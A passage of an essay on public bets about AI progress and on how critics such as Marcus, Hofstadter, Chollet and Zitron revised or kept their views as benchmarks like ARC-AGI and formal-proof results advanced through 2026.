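Both men also promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so charities will get $22,000 and the winner will choose which ones. The 91 percent threshold still applies, but more weakly, since Brundage is risking control over $20,000 to gain control over $2,000, and losing won't make either of them poorer. Marcus has more to lose from another sentence in the agreement, in which he and Brundage wrote that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in AGI. Like Tetlock's experts, he has said in advance what should change his mind.

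A panel of judges, approved by both men, will decide the bet. The judges can consult anyone, take months over the decision and consider how general the successful systems are. They are supposed to ask whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count as feasible even if no company has attempted it. This flexibility protects Brundage, but it also makes the result harder to predict.

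### The ten tasks in December 2026

Marcus and Brundage dropped the cooking test, because they wanted to leave out robotics, and added six tasks to the other four from 2022.

| Task | Standard |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Know when to laugh, and invent nothing in the summary |
| Read a new novel | Answer reliably about plot, character and motive |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | New York Times quality, without obvious inventions |
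| Play almost any new video game | Learn the basics within hours, then solve original puzzles |
| Write legal briefs | Persuasive, with no invented cases |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code | Reliably free of bugs |
| Write books, fiction and non-fiction | Pulitzer calibre, with little or no human help |
| Write screenplays | Oscar calibre, with little or no human help |
| Make scientific discoveries | Paradigm-shifting and Nobel calibre, with little or no human help |
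| Formalise published proofs | Convert them into a form suitable for computer checking |

Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two of the ten tasks. Three of the ten mention a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so AI must complete at least one of those three, as a commenter pointed out to Marcus on the newsletter Astral Codex Ten in 2025. Even if AI were certain to complete the other seven, and the three were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 55 percent chance of success for Brundage to have a 91 percent chance of winning.

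The proof task has the strongest evidence of success. The mathematician Daniel Litt thought the original version had problems, and after he discussed it with Davis, the two bettors softened it. An AI now has to formalise 20 papers from different areas. The papers may rely only on results already in the formal libraries or on a limited amount of further reading, and the bettors have not yet set that limit. The test is still strict because the AI must get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 95 percent of such papers would pass about 36 percent of the time, and one that succeeds on 99 percent would pass about 82 percent.

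Models have already produced formal proofs far longer than anything in a typical paper, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. In May, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an AI agent had settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős with formal proofs, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In both cases, the machine was formalising arguments it had helped to find. Translating twenty papers by other people is a different task, because human authors skip steps they consider obvious, but it now looks possible.

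*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided that the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. For success 90 percent of the time, the forecast was only hours or days. Length is therefore no longer the main obstacle. The harder requirement is to produce "bug-free" code "reliably", which few human programmers could promise for 10,000 lines either.

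For the tasks involving films, novels, obituaries, games and briefs, the result depends heavily on how many attempts the judges ask for, which the terms do not specify. Suppose a model invents a case in one legal brief out of 200. It would have a 95 percent chance of writing ten briefs without an invented case, but only an 8 percent chance of writing 500. The terms allow either test. For the obituaries, they rule out only obvious inventions, which makes that task easier for the model.

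OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August included the first construction of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been in doubt. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) judged the question of whether such groups exist to be one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory, and called all ten results "extraordinarily impressive". He also noted that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed should have produced a flood of results. OpenAI's October release came two months after the August results.

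The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since it has no Nobel Prize, and whether any of these results shifted a paradigm. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October papers, though he thought that people who complained about this misunderstood how mathematics progresses. The Riemann proof is the most famous candidate, but it fits this task less well than the October results because of Alpöge's guidance.

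Judging the books and screenplays depends on taste. A panel could read machine-written novels mixed with prize-winning ones, without knowing which were which, but the terms don't require that, and prize juries themselves disagree about what deserves to win. In September 2026 Marcus was still citing Pulitzer-worthy novels as something that only people could write.

In the same post he wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That is defensible if a task counts only once a judge has declared it solved. But it seems much too low as a description of what models could do by then, at least for formal proofs, where the work by Chaudhuri and colleagues and OpenAI's August results were already public.

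Brundage's most plausible route is probably to win the argument about discoveries and then pass all seven of the tasks that don't involve a prize. If AI failed one of those seven, he would also need a great book or a great screenplay. So Marcus could easily win even if AI passed six or seven of the ten tasks, and he would win the same amount as if it had passed none. Paying a fixed sum for each task would have reflected the difference. The terms also don't limit how a system works. A model that relies on Lean counts, so a win for Brundage would be compatible with Marcus's view that AI needs hybrids.

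### Litt concedes early

Litt, who had objected to the wording of the proof task, made his own bet in March 2025. He works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto and had started a social media thread mocking inflated claims about AI. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, challenged him. They bet on whether, by 2030, AI could write number theory papers on its own that were as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt himself would judge the quality. He would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. Readers can therefore infer something about Litt's beliefs from his odds, which they can't do from Marcus's.

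He conceded in early August 2026, after less than 18 months, when OpenAI announced its ten results. He explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that AI had not yet met the condition, but that he expected it to do so very soon.

Litt said he had been wrong to expect slower progress, and wrong to assume that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Models do excellent work, but only on what he called "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. He said they still lack many of the skills that mathematicians use, but are so strong in other ways that they can often do without them. He could therefore keep part of his original scepticism while admitting that he had lost.

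Besiroglu had earlier taken the other side, when he and Matthew Barnett, who researches trends in AI, offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction-market page, they bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. One milestone was a score above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Updates to their offer, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, record that Barnett thought by November 2022 that he would probably lose, and that he conceded the following March. Besiroglu did not concede until December 2023, two years before the deadline.

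### Caplan expects to lose

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubted AI because he doubts most exciting claims. He reckoned that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. After ChatGPT earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm exam, he bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam and substitute an older one.

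About three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, an A, on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even chance of an A by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

Caplan then tested the easiest reason to dismiss the result, which was that GPT-4 might have seen his answers online, by giving it an exam for a completely new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that it got the highest score in the class. Some of his readers thought his questions and marking favoured his own political views, though such a bias would, if anything, have made the result more impressive. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said that he would probably lose the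 bet and had rethought his view of AI.

But Caplan did not concede the bet, and still gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That estimate is coherent. If GPT-4 had a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam, and the exams were independent, it would miss an A on two or more of the six about 11 percent of the time. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett was also unsure that GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet. Barnett had paid his $500 in advance, so waiting cost Caplan nothing, and Caplan cheerfully noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay.

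Caplan publicly changed his opinion within months but put off paying. He had won all 23 of his previous bets that had come due, and conceding would have ended a streak that was part of his public image. That may have contributed to the delay, but his stated reasons are enough to explain it.

### Alexander wins too soon

Scott Alexander took the optimistic side of a bet about image generators, and he was the one who had trouble admitting that the result was not yet in. In June 2022, DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Alexander expected better models to fix such errors soon. A commenter called Vitor replied that the errors showed the lack of an internal model of the world.

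They bet $100 on five prompts, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a raven with a key in its mouth. A model would get ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one try was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. Three months later Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won it for him. His readers objected so strongly that Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his staff to mark the pictures. Alexander gives the later history in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

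| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Alexander accepted Surge's verdict in 2022 and agreed to wait. In June 2025 Gwern confirmed that Alexander had won. Alexander now thinks the judges were right to reject the earlier pictures, which had got some details right by coincidence.

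The bet settled the question about the five prompts, but not the underlying disagreement. GPT-4o still failed when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and forgets part of it. Someone who agreed with Vitor could say that it was the same fault appearing on a harder prompt, and the result of the bet doesn't show which interpretation is right.

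### What made it possible to concede?

Precise wording doesn't seem to have been essential, though it matters more when neither side wants to concede. Litt's bet had the vaguest test, his own opinion of a paper's quality, yet he made the clearest concession. Alexander and Vitor's bet used five exact prompts, and people still argued for years about details such as a llama's tail.

An outside judge was important for the same reason. On the same pictures, Alexander gave himself three points and Surge gave him one, although he was presumably trying to be honest. Litt had no outside judge and could have rejected every machine-written paper until 2030. He chose not to, which suggests that his attitude mattered more than the procedure.

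The stakes were all small. Litt owed $750, Caplan risked $500 and Vitor $100, so none of them had much financial reason to fight over the result. Marcus will give his $2,000 to charity anyway. The money therefore can't explain why some bettors concede more easily than others.

A critic's career and reputation probably matter more than the bet itself. Litt earns his living from mathematics, and he said that from a scientific point of view it was probably better that he had lost, because the new tools should help his field. He lost little standing by conceding, so he had little reason to hold out for an unlikely win. Barnett studies AI trends, so admitting a bad forecast promptly may even help his reputation. Much more of Marcus's career depends on his doubts about language models.

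The comparison is at most suggestive, because it involves only a handful of people and concessions are more likely to make the news than quiet refusals to pay. Litt and Caplan had also bet on narrow abilities that AI then largely demonstrated. Marcus has nothing to concede yet, since his bet with Brundage runs for another year and he may well win it. But he could state his current expectations before the deadline, as Barnett did in November 2022 and Caplan did the following spring, by saying which of the ten tasks he now thinks AI will pass.

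## Which critics changed their minds, and what moved them?

Litt and Caplan's bets gave them a reason to look hard at the results. Douglas Hofstadter and François Chollet changed their minds without having bet. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had thought that human-level machines were hundreds of years away, but in 2023 he said they might be five or twenty years away. In December 2024, Chollet called a model's score on his own puzzles a breakthrough. Marcus and Zitron have made smaller concessions.

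Critics can change their minds about what AI can do, which methods work, how fast progress will be, or whether AI is good for people. A change on one of these doesn't require a change on the others. Hofstadter changed his mind about what AI can do and how soon, and became more frightened of it.

### Hofstadter's doubts

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize, explores how a self can arise from lifeless parts. He believed machines could in principle think, since a computer can simulate a brain, and he regarded sceptics such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus as the enemy. But he had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he assumed it would take hundreds of years to make such rigid machines think flexibly.

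In the book, he predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, because doing so would require general intelligence. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him that the best players recognise kinds of position at a glance, and that programs could not reach their level by searching through moves.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching through moves. Music upset Hofstadter more, because he said he would have staked his life on his forecast about it. He played a mazurka that a program called EMI had composed in the style of Chopin, and its coherence troubled him deeply. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist perform one mazurka by EMI and a little-known one by Chopin. Many of the faculty thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

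In May 2014 Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess and that AI terrified him. Melanie Mitchell, who attended, described the meeting in a 2019 book, which a commenter quotes at length in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

Douglas Hofstadter gave his fullest public account of his change of mind in *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim. By then, programs had beaten the best Go players, translated between languages and answered difficult questions in ordinary prose. He said that his core beliefs were collapsing, which he called "a very traumatic experience", and that AI might soon be far more intelligent than people. He was torn between expecting this in five years, expecting it in twenty and having no idea when.

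He also changed his mind about how thinking works. He told Kim he would never have guessed that deep thought could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. (Commenters on the interview pointed out that a language model does have a kind of loop, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input.) He concluded that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had believed when he wrote his books.

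Hofstadter still distrusted what the models wrote. ChatGPT had recently given him a proof that 3n + 1 is odd for every whole number n, which is false when n is 1. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes a passage he wrote that summer, in which he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience beyond text as reliable authorities. This criticism is compatible with what he said in the interview, because somebody can expect machines to overtake people within twenty years and still think it foolish to believe what the machines write today. But one reader found the two so different that he wondered whether the interview was a deepfake.

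Gwern, who had refereed Alexander's bet, posted extracts from the interview in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He noted that Hofstadter's public criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had circulated widely, although Hofstadter had been expressing fears in private since at least 2014. Someone who read only the criticisms would have dated his change of mind years too late. In 2014 he still described himself as very sceptical of the scenarios that scared him, so he may not have been hiding a settled opinion.

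### Chollet and o3

Chollet's change is easier to date because he had built the test that prompted it. Each puzzle in the original ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of small grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules require only ideas that young children have, such as counting, symmetry and what makes something an object. Chollet made every puzzle different so that memorising solutions would not help.

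In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (June 2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a language model might score 80 percent on his ARC test within a year. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical". He thought that models fetched memorised solutions and could not put together new ones. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks unlike anything in its training. When Patel asked whether a score of 80 percent would put AI on track for AGI, Chollet answered "quite possibly, yes", but he wanted the score to come from a model whose developers had not trained it on material that anticipated the test.

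OpenAI announced the result six months later, on 20 December. Its o3 model scored 75.7 percent on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had withheld from the public, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent that year.

Chollet accepted this result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls it "a genuine breakthrough" and says that all intuitions about AI's capabilities will need updating. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, the ability he had asked to see in June. He also advised people to plan for such systems to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

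Chollet could have discounted o3's result for several reasons. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, by a later estimate, compared with about $5 for a person. The extra computing cut the failure rate only from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. Chollet and his colleagues published these limitations alongside the scores but didn't use them to dismiss the result.

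Chollet kept his opinion of pure scaling. He argued that nobody could have got these scores by adding computing power to GPT-4, and that o3 proved that "architecture is everything". He suspected that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them, which resembled the combination of deep learning and program search that he had long recommended. He acknowledged two differences from that approach. The "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, not code that a computer could run and check, and he believed that the system depended on examples of reasoning labelled by experts.

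Chollet said that this account of o3 was speculative. If o3 mostly worked like o1, writing a long chain of reasoning with the usual kind of network, then the training had changed much more than the architecture. The narrower claim about pure scaling has held up better. Chollet still maintained in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale initial training "has plateaued on true generalization". As of March 2026, models without the extra reasoning step still did badly on the original puzzles.

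Chollet was less right about how hard it would be to make models do more computing while answering. Patel had told him that many supporters of scaling agreed that models needed this, but expected it to be fairly simple to add. Chollet replied, "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything." OpenAI released o1 three months later and showed o3 three months after that. The extra computing turned out to be important, as Chollet had argued, but the supporters of scaling had a better idea of how soon it would arrive. The December announcement does not discuss this part of the disagreement.

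### Two more tests

In the same announcement, Chollet described the next tests. ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022. Early trials suggested that o3 might score below 30 percent on it, while he expected a smart person to score over 95 percent. A third test would abandon the grid format. Chollet was candid about replacing the old test, since he said that models had largely passed it and described its successors before releasing them.

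ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3 followed in 2026 and consists of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The scores since 2020 are:

| Date | OpenAI model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7–87.5% | | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | | 0.4% |
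| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7–99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The spring figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Google and Anthropic also had models above 97 percent on the third test by November.

GPT-6 has two scores because ARC Prize tested its strongest version, Astra, with two kinds of supporting software. The standard kind let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the second kind to GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent with the first. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected TNW's own coverage on this point. The fair comparison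 is between Astra's 62.7 percent with the standard software and GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent, which is still an enormous improvement in two months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, also admits that the team had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, even in games it finished. Astra instead needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize called this "a material milestone" but did not call Astra AGI. It had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

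That is consistent, but Chollet had also given a more general criterion in December 2024. He wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for regular humans but hard for AI. The original puzzles, published in 2019, stayed hard for AI for five years, while AI scores on the games rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent within months. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Most people can't do either. Such tests could be very useful, but a model that failed them might still match ordinary people, so they would no longer measure the gap Chollet described in 2024.

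Old quotations can also make a critic look more stubborn than he is. In October 2026, a month after Astra's results, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted an old remark of Chollet's that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet may still believe that OpenAI drew too much of the field into language models, but a reader who saw only that quotation would not learn how he had responded to o3 or Astra.

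### Marcus's partial concessions

In February 2025, Marcus admitted in half a sentence that his essay had not anticipated how well Deep Research might work. In the same post, he stood by his warnings about invented facts and bad reasoning, and gave examples. Deep Research had apparently made up many of the numbers in a report on tariffs, and it had trouble working out which athletes had played for which teams at a given time.

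Marcus praised Claude Code more warmly in the spring of 2026, but he counted its success as a success for hybrid systems. He did the same with Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the day ARC Prize released its analysis, he wrote that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". He then called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of the world, something he had spent nearly a decade campaigning for.

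He has some support for this from ARC Prize, which also describes Astra's notes as symbolic. While playing one game, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a series of changes it planned to make to coloured mechanisms. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that found paths through a maze and another that predicted how patrols would move.

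Marcus had argued that networks needed to be combined with symbolic machinery, but here a neural network invented the symbolic notation itself after training. In the standard test, the model read its own notes back, and no outside program ran them. Marcus can fairly claim that explicit symbols are useful for this kind of problem. The result is less favorable to the idea that engineers have to supply them, and his post does not discuss the possibility that a network could invent its own.

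Marcus also raised doubts that a supporter of Astra could share. He said that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how it worked, that its new ability might not be robust, and that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. He suspected that it would struggle a lot with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize likewise noted that its own games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most situations in life.

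On 6 September Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write a definition of AGI but now preferred the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Forrester thought several of those tasks looked more like superintelligence. The tasks date from December 2024, so Marcus did not invent them to escape Astra's results. But if he has two standards and applies only the harder one, he should also say how Astra does on the easier one.

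### Zitron's limited concession

Zitron had more to revise, because he had denied that models were improving at all. According to Luu, he repeatedly argued in 2024 and 2025 that, for fundamental reasons, language models could not get better. In mid-2026 he admitted to limited improvement in some areas, though other statements he made around then imply that there had been none since 2023. When the host of one interview remarked that people who used AI agents for work had found them better than a year earlier, Zitron answered, "have they?"

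This account is second-hand, and Luu finds Zitron's work exasperating, so Zitron's concession may have been clearer than it sounds. Luu does not say what prompted it. The concession is only about what AI can do. Zitron can reasonably keep his main claim, that AI is a bad business, since a company can lose money on an excellent product.

Some of Zitron's readers seem less willing to concede than he is. When people quote his earlier claims about fundamental limits, his defenders often deny that he made them. After Luu published the review, a fair number of people wrote in to insist that models had not improved since 2023 or 2024. To admit more, Zitron would have to tell these readers that they were wrong too.

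### Critics who hold their ground

Rodney Brooks has had little to retract, because he never claimed that progress had already ended. When he compared neural networks with steam power, he accepted the progress so far and gave no date for a stall.

In March 2026, Yann LeCun still rejected language models as a route to human-level intelligence, and his company is instead building systems around a learned model of the world. Astra's notes count against the claim that language models can't form such models at all, but they count much less against LeCun's prediction that a machine will need a different design to cope with the physical world, where the rules are not fixed and nobody can write down the whole scene in a line of shorthand. A household robot would test his view better than another puzzle would.

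Emily Bender objects mainly to what people claim about AI and to what companies do with it. In September 2026 she and Alex Hanna were still criticizing executives' announcements of superhuman machines. She also argues that language models produce text without understanding it, and she would not accept a test score, however high, as a measure of understanding.

Hofstadter rejects that charge for reasons that don't depend on benchmarks. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences from randomly chosen words. He told Kim that its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. He thinks words acquire meaning when they correspond to real things consistently over a long time, and that the words of today's chatbots increasingly do, so he calls it "misleading" to say that everything they produce is meaningless. Bender could reply that the correspondence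 comes from the people who wrote the training text. They disagree about what meaning is, and neither Astra's score nor the Riemann proof would settle that.

### Did larger stakes mean smaller changes?

The table below sets the changes beside what each person had invested in the earlier view.

| Critic | Stake | Size of change | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | A famous book and a theory of the mind | Large, on ability and timing | Full, but years after his private doubts |
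| Chollet | A test and a prize, later a laboratory | Large on ability, small on method | Immediate, with the scores |
| Marcus | A newsletter, books and a search for investors | Moderate on ability, none on method | Mixed with claims of vindication |
| Zitron | A newsletter and a podcast | Small, on ability | Partial, alongside statements that contradict it |
| LeCun | A company worth billions of dollars | None on language models since 2023 | No concession |

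At first glance, the critics with more money at stake changed their minds less. Hofstadter, who had no product to sell, reversed his position, while LeCun, who has a billion dollars from investors, has not changed his at all.

The order depends heavily on what counts as a stake. If personal attachment matters more than money, Hofstadter belongs near the bottom of the table, because he had worked on these questions all his life and said he would have staked his life on one of the answers. Yet he changed his mind the most. Chollet is also hard to place, because he had a large stake but conceding did not harm it. His reputation rested on a test that language models could not pass, but the test became much more famous when one passed it, and ARC Prize presented the scores alongside Sam Altman.

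A critic's financial stake may also result from their conviction. LeCun had turned against language models and proposed an alternative at least three years before his company raised money. People who are very sure of an idea are more likely to found a company on it, and they would probably be slow to abandon the idea even without investors.

The critics were also defending different claims. Chollet had named a test and a score, so he could check his claim directly against o3's result. Marcus's claim that pure scaling won't produce AGI is compatible with o3, Claude Code and Astra, because none of them is a product of pure scaling and none is clearly AGI. He could be reasoning well and still barely change his view on that claim. It is harder to defend his silence about what a network that invents its own symbols means for his view of hybrids.

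Five hand-picked cases could not establish a cause even if their order were beyond dispute. Suppose stakes have no effect and someone picks five critics from a pool of ten. There are 252 possible sets, and each has a 1 in 120 chance of lining up perfectly, from the largest stake with the smallest change to the smallest stake with the largest change. On average, about two of the sets would line up by luck. The people in the table were also chosen because they are famous or because they changed their minds, which makes them a poor sample.

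These cases do suggest that critics move furthest when a result bears on a test they chose themselves. Hofstadter had written down his prediction about chess and Chollet had built the puzzles, so neither could easily say that someone else had misunderstood what he was asking for. Marcus also has his own list, the ten tasks, but no result has yet clearly met most of them.

How people approach a critic may also matter. Some who have corrected Marcus politely report that he admits mistakes, though others disagree. The LessWrong user who retested his tables of American states had written a rather mocking post about him. The two later talked on Twitter, and the user reported that they had smoothed things over a bit.
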